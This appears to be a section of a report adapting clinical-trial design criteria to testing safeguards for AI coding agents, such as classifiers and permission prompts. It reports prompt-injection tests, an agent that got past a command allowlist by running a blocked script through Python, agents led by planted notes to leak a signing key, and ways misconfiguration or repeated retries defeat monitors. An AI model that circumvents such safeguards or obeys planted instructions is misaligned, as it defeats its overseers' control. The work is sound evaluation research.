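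An agent's suspicion that it is being tested mainly changes how many dangerous actions it proposes, and so how many the safeguard has to catch. If the safeguard is itself a model, its own suspicion could also affect its miss rate. The models in EvalDetectBench recognised tests from session records, which are similar to what an action classifier reads. None of these studies examined whether classifiers are stricter in tests than in live use.

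Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. The model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. But the simulation predicted one kind of misbehaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools the model could use. They estimate that with a perfect match, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Differences in tools may matter more for agents, which depend on tools much more heavily than the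 chats in this study did.

### How people behave in laboratories and at home

People may also change their behaviour when they know that researchers are watching, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect. As with models, the change can go in either direction. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of the warnings that browsers show before opening a suspicious website. In a 2006 study, 68 per cent of participants clicked through a warning. The researchers thought the true rate might be higher, because the participants knew they should be looking for signs of danger.

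Other laboratories seem to have made people careless. In a 2007 study of 57 people, 53 per cent ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those who used their own passwords did. The rest were playing a role, so their own accounts were not at risk. In a later study, 46 per cent of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

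The comparison between people and models has limits. Researchers can hide a study's purpose from people or watch them through software already running on their computers, but a model may infer a test's purpose from the files and tasks it is given. On the other hand, researchers can run a model through the same scenario repeatedly with its internal signals altered, as Anthropic did.

The early studies suggested that people ignore browser warnings. To check this in ordinary use, Akhawe and Felt analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through.

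| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL (the browser can't verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warning types, people heeded most of the warnings. Firefox's SSL warning allows the closest comparison with the laboratory. Two earlier laboratory studies of a similar warning had found click-through rates between 55 and 80 per cent, but the field rate was 33 per cent, so people were more careful in ordinary use. Chrome's field rate was 70.2 per cent, well within the laboratory range, so no single correction would have made the laboratory results accurate predictions for both browsers.

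Click-through rates measure mistakes better for some warnings than for others. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so clicking through was usually a mistake. SSL warnings often result from a website's faulty configuration, and ignoring them can be reasonable. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. A person who avoided one suspicious site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome.

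The browser results suggest that people with their own files at stake might refuse more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did. But most prompts from a coding agent concern harmless actions, which makes them more like SSL warnings than malware warnings. In Chrome, people clicked through the most common SSL error 82 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for expired certificates, which were rarer. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue. Only a field study of agent prompts could show whether fatigue or the greater stakes has more effect.

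### What a score of 5 requires

The browser study would score 5 for setting, because people saw real warnings on their own computers while visiting websites they had chosen. A safeguard meant for companies in general needs an equivalent test at several organisations, on their own systems and with their ordinary permissions.

A trial needs several organisations because the effect of permissions depends on the work the agents do. Davidovich and colleagues found that the strictest policy cut the success rate from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent on the 32 tasks whose standard solution it broke. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, the success rate hardly changed. Results from a company whose agents mostly do tasks of the second kind would therefore be a poor guide for a company whose agents do the first. But if a company wants to guide only its own decision, testing on its own systems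 is enough for a score of 5.

A cautious IT department may unintentionally make the test less realistic by giving the agent an account with very few rights, even if the safeguard only records what it would have blocked. The agent then works on live systems but can't do what a normal employee's agent could, so the score should fall to perhaps 3. A realistic copy of a company's systems, with normal permissions but no real customers, might also score 3. A single company's live systems would score 4 if the result is meant to apply to other companies too. These intermediate scores are new suggestions.

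A live test also needs to last long enough. The weekly click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11.2 to 24.9 per cent, although the warning stayed the same. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate depended on which sites were listed as dangerous at the time. If Google had tested the warning for only one week, its result could have been off by a factor of two, even in a perfectly realistic setting.

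## Is the safeguard tested as organisations will configure and run it?

Two companies can run the same action classifier on similar live systems and get different miss rates, because administrators at each company decide what the classifier treats as safe. One company might also have an on-call security team to answer the classifier's prompts, while another leaves each prompt to whoever started the agent.

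PRECIS-2 covers the administrators' choices under flexibility (delivery) and the available staff under organisation. Loudon and colleagues give a 2 for flexibility (delivery) to a trial of a drug infusion during caesarean sections, because its protocol gave detailed instructions for the infusion and for managing complications. They give a 5 for organisation to a glaucoma surgery trial, because fully qualified eye surgeons operated in their usual clinics without extra staff, training or equipment.

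The providers of a safeguard are its vendor and the administrators who set it up. Together, they choose the classifier's model and version, its block rules, the destinations it trusts, the tools it inspects, what happens after a block, and who reviews the difficult cases.

### One action's route through auto mode

Suppose an agent in Claude Code tries to upload a test report to its company's cloud storage. In auto mode, the upload can pass through five steps. Anthropic described them in March 2026, and its later documentation adds many of the settings mentioned here.

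1. Claude Code compares the upload with fixed permission rules. A "deny" rule blocks it, an "ask" rule sends it to the user, and an "allow" rule lets it run without the classifier. An administrator who has allowed the company's upload command may therefore also have allowed the agent to upload the wrong file. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits any Python script. Administrators can make it suspend all of them for shell commands, but every command then has to wait for the classifier.
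2. Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit most files in the project folder, without consulting the classifier. (This exemption accounted for many of the misses in AmPermBench.) The upload doesn't qualify. A company that keeps all its software in one folder exempts more files in this way than a company with a separate folder for each service.
3. The classifier's fast filter would probably flag the upload, because by default only the project folder and the project's existing online copies count as trusted. Anthropic wrote the instruction that makes the filter err towards blocking, but organisations can now choose which model runs the classifier.
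4. The slower stage reasons about the upload and applies the block rules. Hard blocks always hold. Soft blocks hold unless a listed exception or a specific instruction from the user overrides them. Administrators can edit the rules and the list of trusted destinations in plain English, so one line naming the company's storage would probably clear the upload.
5. If the classifier blocks the upload, the agent looks for another way, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Organisations can't change those thresholds, but they do decide whether anyone is there to answer.

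The list of trusted destinations can greatly affect the false-block rate. Anthropic advises administrators to start by adding their company's code repositories and main internal services, because this removes the most common mistaken blocks. In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 harmless actions write to company storage that nobody has listed. If the classifier blocks them all, the false-block rate is at least 5 per cent, more than twelve times the 0.4 per cent that Anthropic measured on its own employees' work. Anthropic does not say which destinations it had listed for that test.

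A small configuration mistake can also remove much of the protection. Administrators who write their own soft-block rules have to include a marker that stands for Anthropic's built-in ones. If they leave it out when trying to add a rule, their list replaces the built-in rules, including those against running downloaded code and overwriting a project's shared history. Even when a soft block is written correctly, a developer's personal exceptions can override it.

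A company's network equipment can also cause false blocks. Claude Code can get the classifier's verdict from a server, and according to Anthropic it denies the action if the reply arrives incomplete or unreadable. If a company's proxy cuts replies short, Claude Code blocks harmless actions even when the classifier has allowed them.

Anthropic has also changed what happens after repeated blocks in an unattended session. In March, the session ended once it reached the threshold. According to the later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. If a classifier misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, as in the earlier example, an agent has a 43 per cent chance of getting one through in three independent attempts and about an 84 per cent chance in ten. The real figures are probably lower, partly because Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block,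 but the risk can change a great deal even if the classifier's miss rate stays the same.

Reports from customers are hard to interpret without details of how they configured the safeguard and how many of its blocks were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But mistaken blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

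### Security settings in six coding agents

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined what security settings do in other products in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They studied harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools and authorises its actions. They surveyed 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms each. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, and could not determine whether it was present in the other 112.

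Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 (53 per cent) are off by default. These figures include auto-approve modes, which remove protection, and audit logs, which only record what happened. Without those two categories, 81 of 153 are off by default, which is still 53 per cent. A test with one of these mechanisms switched on therefore gives little evidence of how well customers who never change the default are protected.

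Zhu and colleagues then tested nine mechanisms in six harnesses, using 23 coding tasks. They planted misleading or malicious material in the files, tools and services that the agent would consult. In one task, they claimed in the maintenance notes that the agent had to empty a job queue before applying a repair. Every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2, and ran each task ten times per setting. Where a harness allowed it, the researchers compared runs with the mechanism on and off, keeping the other security settings fixed.

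Automated checks measured how much of the requested work was complete and how many of the attacker's intended effects had occurred. The table gives the share of checks that were positive, averaged over the harnesses that allowed both settings. The first row shows the effect of turning auto-approve off, which reverses the comparison Zhu and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Attack effects, off → on | Completed work, off → on |
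|---|---|---|
| Review of the agent's requests | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
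| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for injected instructions (one harness) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

The mechanisms protect these agents on average, but the loss of completed work ranges from none to about half. Forbidding certain commands even increased the amount of valid work, partly because some attacks would have made the work invalid. In one task, the planted instructions led agents to copy a secret signing key into their reports, which made the reports invalid.

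Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks, with attacks designed around it, so the table doesn't rank the mechanisms. In the tests of allowed commands, for instance, the attack needed a program that was not on the list. An attacker who knew the list would probably choose a different program.

Of the 162 checks lost to network isolation, 161 were in work that needed the network. In one task, Claude Code's network rules blocked a malicious program from sending data out, but they also blocked the package registry from which the agent had to install software. An administrator would probably have allowed the registry after the first complaint and might still have blocked the attacker's address. That configuration could have preserved most of the work and most of the protection, but the comparison didn't include it.

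The averages also hide large differences between products. Limits on file locations cut attack effects from 100 per cent to zero in OpenAI's Codex CLI but left them at 97.5 per cent in Claude Code. A list of allowed commands cut them from 100 to 23.3 per cent in Claude Code, but only to 95 per cent in a harness called gptme. One agent got around its list by using the Python interpreter, which was allowed, to run a script that the harness had just blocked.

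Results varied just as much when a model reviewed the agent's requests, even though the reviewer was always Qwen3.8-27B. With review on, attack effects occurred in 3.3 per cent of checks in Google's Gemini CLI and 81.7 per cent in Codex CLI, while both completed about 95 per cent of the work. Qwen Code had no attack effects but completed only half the work. The harnesses probably differ in which requests they send for review and how they handle a refusal. Because a model stood in for the human approver, the results also don't measure how well a person would have done.

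These comparisons would score 1 for delivery on the adapted scale because the researchers fixed the configuration, which was reasonable for finding out what each mechanism does. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a different model could change the results and that containers and simulated services don't fully reproduce real deployments.

### A classifier that changed between tests

In Apollo Research's two-week pilot, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12 per cent with one version of the classifier to 7 per cent with a later one. Between the tests, Anthropic acted on Apollo's recommendations and gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and the state of the project's files. It also added rules about where sensitive data could go.

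On the attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 withheld attacks, the same 12 per cent as overall. The new version would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the other 880, so it would miss 78 in total. The miss rate would fall to about 8 per cent, but a company particularly exposed to attacks like those 18 would be worse off than before.

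Anthropic was right to fix the classifier's known weaknesses rather than preserve a test result, but the 12 per cent miss rate describes a version that customers no longer use. If a trial had combined equal numbers of attacks from before and after the change, its average miss rate of 9.5 per cent would not have described either version.

The 7 per cent may also be out of date. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, but Anthropic now lists Sonnet 5 as the default and has added block rules in several later releases. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) proposes repeating such tests when new versions of a monitor appear, since vendors can update monitors without releasing a new agent model. The earlier result is still a useful warning, because a new version may have weaknesses nobody has looked for yet.

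Researchers can freeze the classifier's version for the length of a trial, which makes the result easier to explain but lowers the delivery score if customers normally receive updates. Or they can define the treatment as the classifier plus the vendor's ordinary updates. The result then applies to a maintained service, and the report should give the dates and versions it covers. Neither approach would justify combining Apollo's two tests into one miss rate, because the attacks were chosen to expose weaknesses that Anthropic then tried to fix.

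### Fixed and free configuration

Fixing the configuration, like fixing the version, makes results easier to explain. If attacks fall when a mechanism is turned on and nothing else changes, the mechanism probably caused the fall. If administrators can configure the safeguard freely, the result is closer to what customers will get, but a failure is harder to explain. The classifier may have judged badly, an administrator may have deleted the built-in rules by accident, or an allow rule may have kept the action from reaching the classifier.

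A test that uses a fixed configuration can still be pragmatic if most customers use that configuration. The default settings may be a good approximation of what individual subscribers use, since subscribers have no administrator to change them. The approximation is probably less accurate for a large company with its own storage, code repositories and security policies.

Safeguard researchers can partly avoid this dilemma because they can run the same recorded actions through a classifier under several configurations, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient with a different technique. Claude Code can print the rules that the classifier is using, so a trial could let administrators configure auto mode freely and save the result. Researchers could then compare the classifier's verdicts under each company's settings with those under the defaults. If they also used the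 same classifier version and gave it the same context, any consistent difference would come from the settings. The comparison would not show what the agent would have done after a different verdict, so it could help explain the trial's result but not replace it.

### Expert tuning and dedicated reviewers

Extra resources don't lower a trial's organisation score if they are an essential part of the treatment and are declared as such in the protocol. Loudon and colleagues gave the network of intensive care trials on severe lung failure a score of 1 partly because nobody had planned for its additional equipment at the design stage. A team therefore can't decide after a successful trial that its extra resources were part of the treatment.

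Under this rule, improvements that Anthropic's specialists make to the classifier every customer receives don't lower the score, because they are part of the product. If the same specialists spent a week writing one company's list of trusted destinations for a trial, their help would lower the score unless customers would normally get it too. Claude Code's built-in setup command, which drafts such a list from a project's files and recent commands, would not count as extra help, because it comes with the product.

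The same applies to the people who review blocked actions. In an invented example, a company has 500 developers, and the classifier checks 200 harmless actions a day from each developer's agents, or 100,000 in total. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, it blocks 400 of them. If a security reviewer spends three minutes on each, these false blocks alone take 20 hours a day, which is work for two or three full-time reviewers. At the 5 per cent rate from the earlier example, they would take 250 hours a day and need about 31 reviewers.

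If researchers lend a company three security reviewers for a trial of a classifier, they test the classifier with staff the company doesn't otherwise have. They can define the treatment as "the classifier plus three security reviewers", but the result then supports buying the classifier and paying the reviewers' salaries. A company that installs only the classifier can't expect the same protection.

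Reviewers also have to be available when the agents are working. Anthropic reports that the company Nuro runs research agents in auto mode overnight and that staff review the finished code in the morning. If a trial of such agents paid someone to watch for prompts all night, that person would count as an extra resource, even if the classifier and its settings were the same as Nuro's.

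## What happens when users can ignore, weaken or switch off the safeguard?

Even if a company configures a safeguard well and hires enough reviewers, its developers may soon undo much of that work. They can approve prompts without reading them, tell the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands, or start sessions with every check off. PRECIS-2 covers these choices in its "flexibility (adherence)" domain, and its "primary analysis" domain covers whether researchers still count the people who make them.

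The log records a prompt and an answer whether the user approved carefully or carelessly. If the user has granted a standing permission, the log contains no prompts for the commands it covers. Only sessions with the checks off are easy to identify, so researchers who measure adherence by counting the sessions in which a safeguard was on will miss careless approvals and standing permissions.

### What approval rates reveal

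In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. It attributes such high rates largely to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone does not establish it, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too:

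approval rate = (harmless share of prompts × share of harmless prompts approved) + (dangerous share of prompts × share of dangerous prompts approved)

An approval rate of 97 per cent does not show whether users read the prompts. If 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.5 per cent, and a user who never looks approves them all. In that case, users who approve 97 per cent must be refusing at least 25 harmless prompts in every 1,000, perhaps because they want the task done differently. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is also ambiguous, because users may have grown more tired or the agent may have made fewer requests that people object to.

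Anthropic contrasts the 3 per cent of prompts that users refuse with the 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans that they reject. This suggests that many users do read plans, but a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting it is an ordinary way to ask for changes. To find out how many dangerous commands people approve, researchers need prompts that they know to be dangerous. The experiment with paid testers used such prompts, and the testers refused only 13.6 per cent of them, and fewer still late in long sessions.

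Software practitioners give several reasons for approving agents' permission requests without much thought. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 people answered questions about these requests. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. In the interviews, one practitioner said they had stopped caring after the agent repeatedly asked for similar permissions, and that there were too many requests to go through. Another, describing a task due in three hours, said they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

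Some interviewees also paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, which can be sensible. Similarly, 77 per cent of the survey's respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests. People who do this could approve nearly everything and still stop most dangerous commands. But these are self-reports, and the paid testers rarely stopped even clearly dangerous commands.

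Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise automated systems for a long time pay less attention, lose practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing. This makes them less able to recognise a mistake even when they look for one. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from people who use AI for writing or analysis, so it is unclear how quickly this happens to someone supervising a coding agent. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a two-week trial of a confirmation step will overstate the protection that the step gives in its second year of use.

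### People who check and still miss the fault

Careful-looking behaviour doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

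The participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a result. The table shows their progress.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
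| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults without completing all these stages. In 23 tasks the extra checks were only generic, and in another five they concerned a risk unrelated to the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

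Participants were also poor judges of their own success. They gave confidence ratings for 43 silent faults they had failed to fix, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of this difference may be the time needed to repair a fault after finding it.

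The study concerns finished code, so its 39 per cent success rate is not an estimate of how often people catch a dangerous command. A permission prompt contains less to examine, and most people spend only seconds on it. The success rate also varied by task, from 8 to 75 per cent. But the study is a good reason not to measure adherence by activity, because counting any extra check as proper engagement would have given 92 per cent adherence among people who missed most of the faults.

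### Standing permissions

Users who tire of approval prompts can write a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent had allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent had allowed everything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data elsewhere. If both percentages refer to all active users, as seems likely, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

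These users may not think they have switched anything off. Claude Code still prompts them about other actions, so the confirmation step appears to be working. A narrow rule that allows only a code formatter would spare them many prompts with much less risk.

Yan's participants, who had no software background, used standing rules very differently, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 that the user's task required, and the "allow" rules let 15 overreaching actions through. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until a prompt appears, and participants then often decided badly. Those who had written rules approved 66.8 per cent of prompts for overreaching actions, compared with 40.3 per cent for those who had to decide on every action.

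Part of that gap arises because someone who writes "never" for private information, for example, isn't prompted about it, which leaves more permissive people to answer. But this cannot explain the whole gap. The 35 people who wrote rules faced 245 overreaching actions and approved 133 at a prompt, so their approval rate would have been 54 per cent even if they had refused the other 112. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan cautions that the experiment cannot identify the reason.

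A weakness of the experiment is that 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules joined in a later round of recruitment that assigned everyone to the rules group. When Yan analysed only the randomly assigned participants, the result was similar. The rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 10 to 40 points. The interval is so wide because only 16 people in that analysis had written rules.

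Participants also approved actions they had said they didn't want. Before the simulated day began, they said whether they would want the assistant to do certain things automatically, after asking, or never. In 56 cases, a participant who had chosen "ask" for a category was then prompted to approve an overreaching action in it that they had said should never happen. Participants approved 24 of these actions. Surveying users about what they want a safeguard to stop is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they allow.

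The contrast with Claude Code also suggests that short studies underestimate how far people weaken a safeguard. Yan's participants wrote their rules before they had seen any prompts, in a session that lasted about 11 minutes. Claude Code users can write a rule after answering the same prompt for the fiftieth time. The two groups differ in other ways, including technical skill, but only the Claude Code users had time to become impatient. Anthropic reports that the share of users with permissive rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, a two-week trial would record a rise of only about two points.

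### Switching the safeguard off

Twenty-five per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with all permission prompts bypassed, but the percentage of dangerous actions that occur without a safeguard could be lower or higher. One developer may skip the prompts because the agent is working in a disposable copy of the project, where it can do little harm. Another may skip them so that the agent can make sweeping changes overnight without interruption.

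How often people switch a safeguard off also depends on how much it annoys them. Anthropic says the company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. A classifier that rarely blocks harmless actions may therefore protect more people than a stricter one, even if it misses more dangerous actions while it is on.

For a confirmation step, the equivalent remedy is to ask at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a method for deciding when an agent should pause for approval during a long task. It looks for the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time, which depends on a trade-off between frequent checks and expensive repairs. In simplified form:

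expected cost of a checkpoint = time to confirm + chance of an error since the last checkpoint × time to find, correct and redo the work

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − pⁿ. For an online shopping task of eight steps, the researchers assumed that p was 87.5 per cent, which gave the agent a 66 per cent chance of making at least one error. Users who checked only at the end would often have to search the whole sequence for the error and redo everything after it.

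Forty-eight people tested the method by supervising a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single confirmation at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the error came late.

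People who like a confirmation step are presumably less inclined to switch it off, but the experiment did not give them that option. It also compared checkpoints with a single final check, not with a prompt for every command, which is what tires Claude Code users. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which gave participants a strong reason to keep paying attention.

The method is also unsuitable for dangerous actions in its present form, because it takes only time into account. An agent can refill a shopping basket but cannot restore someone's only backup after deleting it. If the agent got 99.9 per cent of steps right, the chance of an error in eight steps would be below 1 per cent, and the method would schedule very few checks, no matter how harmful an error could be. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions.

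### Three analyses of the same trial

The protection a group of users receives depends on both how well the safeguard works and how often it is on when something dangerous happens:

overall catch rate = share of dangerous actions attempted with the safeguard on × catch rate while it is on

Suppose a classifier catches 89 per cent of dangerous actions when it is on, and users switch it off in 25 per cent of sessions. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, the classifier catches 0.75 × 0.89, or about 67 per cent of them. If half of the dangerous actions fall in sessions where it is off, it catches 0.5 × 0.89, or about 45 per cent.

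These inputs are only illustrative. The 89 per cent comes from the commands shown to paid testers, and the 25 per cent from users who bypassed permission prompts, not a classifier. People would probably leave a classifier on more often if it interrupted them less than prompts do. But the example shows how much the overall result depends on who switches the safeguard off, which a test with the classifier always on cannot measure. A stricter classifier could also catch less overall. If it caught 95 per cent when on but annoyed people into switching it off in 35 per cent of sessions, it would catch 62 per cent overall with danger spread evenly, compared with 67 per cent for the original.

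The same trial data can give very different results depending on how researchers treat the sessions in which users switched the classifier off. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 10,000 sessions to start with the classifier on and 10,000 to run without one, and agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions in each group. In the classifier group, users switch it off in 2,500 sessions, and all 500 dangerous actions attempted in those sessions go ahead. The classifier catches 445 of the other 500.

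Researchers could analyse this trial in three ways:

- An intention-to-treat analysis compares the groups as chance assigned them, so all 10,000 sessions in the classifier group count, including the 2,500 without it.
- A per-protocol analysis leaves out sessions that departed from the assigned treatment. The classifier group shrinks to the 7,500 sessions in which users kept it on.
- An as-treated analysis groups sessions by what actually happened. It moves the 2,500 sessions into the group without a classifier.

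The table gives the number of dangerous actions that went ahead under each analysis.

| Analysis | With the classifier | Without it | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 555 in 10,000 sessions | 1,000 in 10,000 sessions | 45% |
| Per-protocol | 55 in 7,500 sessions | 1,000 in 10,000 sessions | 93% |
| As-treated | 55 in 7,500 sessions | 1,500 in 12,500 sessions | 94% |

The per-protocol and as-treated results are higher than the 89 per cent that the classifier catches when it is on, because users switched it off in the riskiest sessions. The per-protocol analysis removes those sessions from the classifier group but leaves similar ones in the comparison group. The as-treated analysis moves them to the comparison group, which makes working without a classifier look more dangerous than it is. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly across sessions, both analyses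 would have given 89 per cent and intention-to-treat 67 per cent.

Of the three, only the intention-to-treat analysis keeps the benefit of randomisation, and it is the relevant one for a vendor choosing a default that users can change. It scores 5 for primary analysis on the adapted scale. To use it, researchers must find out what happened in every session. If their only record of dangerous actions is the classifier's own log, that log will omit the 500 actions in the switched-off sessions, and an analysis labelled intention-to-treat would show 55 harmful actions instead of 555.

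An engineer may also want to know how well the classifier works when people leave it on. Randomisation allows a fairer estimate, because the comparison group should contain about 2,500 sessions whose users would have switched a classifier off if given one, with about 500 dangerous actions among them. Subtracting those from the comparison group's totals leaves 500 dangerous actions in 7,500 sessions. The 55 dangerous actions in sessions where users left the classifier on are 89 per cent fewer. Statisticians call the corresponding difference the complier average causal effect. The calculation assumes that users who switch a classifier off then behave as they would have done without one, which might be wrong if, for example, an earlier block had made them more careful.

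Even this estimate applies only to sessions in which people chose to keep the classifier on. It may not hold for the other quarter of sessions if users could not turn the classifier off, because it might miss a larger share of the dangerous actions in those sessions.

### When forced adherence is part of the safeguard

An administrator who plans to lock a classifier on for everyone needs a trial in which nobody can switch it off. Such a trial would be explanatory if customers could later disable the classifier, but here the lock is part of the treatment. As with extra reviewers, researchers should specify the lock before the trial begins, rather than add it afterwards to explain away the users who opted out.

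When a safeguard is locked on in only one mode, users can avoid it by switching to another. Auto mode suspends the broadest standing permissions, but they apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode. A developer who wants an unrestricted Python rule back can restore it with a keystroke. A trial that counted only the rules in force during auto mode would record better adherence, even if more people had left auto mode to avoid the restriction.

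Even a safeguard that users cannot weaken or switch off controls only the agent. Auto mode never approves some actions, such as sending company code to an outside service. Anthropic says a user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. If the administrator has disabled the other modes, some users will copy the blocked command into their own terminal or use a different agent. The classifier's log would still show a successful block, so a trial of a locked safeguard should also check whether users take the same actions outside the agent.

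It is easier to make people use a safeguard than to make them pay attention to it. A confirmation step can make people wait ten seconds or type the name of the folder they are about to delete. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses of this general kind, as well as rotating the people who supervise. But a mandatory step may only guarantee that people complete it. Dissanayake and colleagues required participants' code to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over, and one participant said afterwards that they had taken the pass to mean the code was correct.

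Occasional reminders that the agent can fail might work better. In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the obvious failure and the silent fault. The second figure comes from just six people, so the effect may be much smaller or may last longer than it suggests. A company could try to produce this effect by occasionally showing its developers a fake dangerous command that cannot run, much as Anthropic did with its paid testers. If the company will keep showing fake commands after the trial, they are part of the safeguard. If it stops when the trial ends, developers will have been more attentive during the trial than they will be in ordinary use.

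## Does the test measure blocked actions or harm prevented?

A company that shows its developers fake dangerous commands can count how many they refuse, but refusing a fake command prevents no harm. Even with real commands, the number a safeguard blocks is a surrogate outcome, meaning it stands in for what people care about, such as lost files, money or working time.

PRECIS-2 covers the choice of measure under "primary outcome" and the length and intensity of observation under "follow-up". Loudon and colleagues give the example of a programme to prevent falls among elderly people living at home. A pragmatic trial would count falls rather than measure bone density or muscle strength, which are only distantly related to whether anyone falls.

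### From a proposed action to a loss

An agent's proposed action goes through several stages before it causes a person any loss, and a test can stop measuring at any of them. For example, an agent might try to delete a folder of signed contracts because it mistook them for old drafts.

| Stage | In the example | A measure taken at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent issues the delete command | Share of runs with a dangerous proposal |
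| Flag | A fast filter marks the command as suspicious | Miss rate of the filter alone |
| Block | The classifier or the user refuses the command | Miss rate of the whole safeguard; approval of a planted prompt |
| Execution | The command runs and the folder disappears | Attack success, in some tests |
| Lasting effect | Nobody can restore the folder | Damage that remains after recovery |
| Loss | Staff spend a week replacing the contracts | Hours, money or data lost |

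Where attack success belongs in this table depends on how a study defines it. Zhu and colleagues looked for the effects that the attacker intended, while other researchers count an attack as successful once the agent issues the harmful call. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured only whether the planted command was blocked, because approving it never ran anything. Anthropic's grading of flagged sessions went further and rated the severity of harm that had already happened.

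The expected loss depends on every stage:

expected loss = dangerous proposals × share that run × share of those with a lasting effect × average loss from each lasting effect

A block rate measures only the second term, so it equals the reduction in loss only if the safeguard leaves the other terms unchanged and causes no damage itself.

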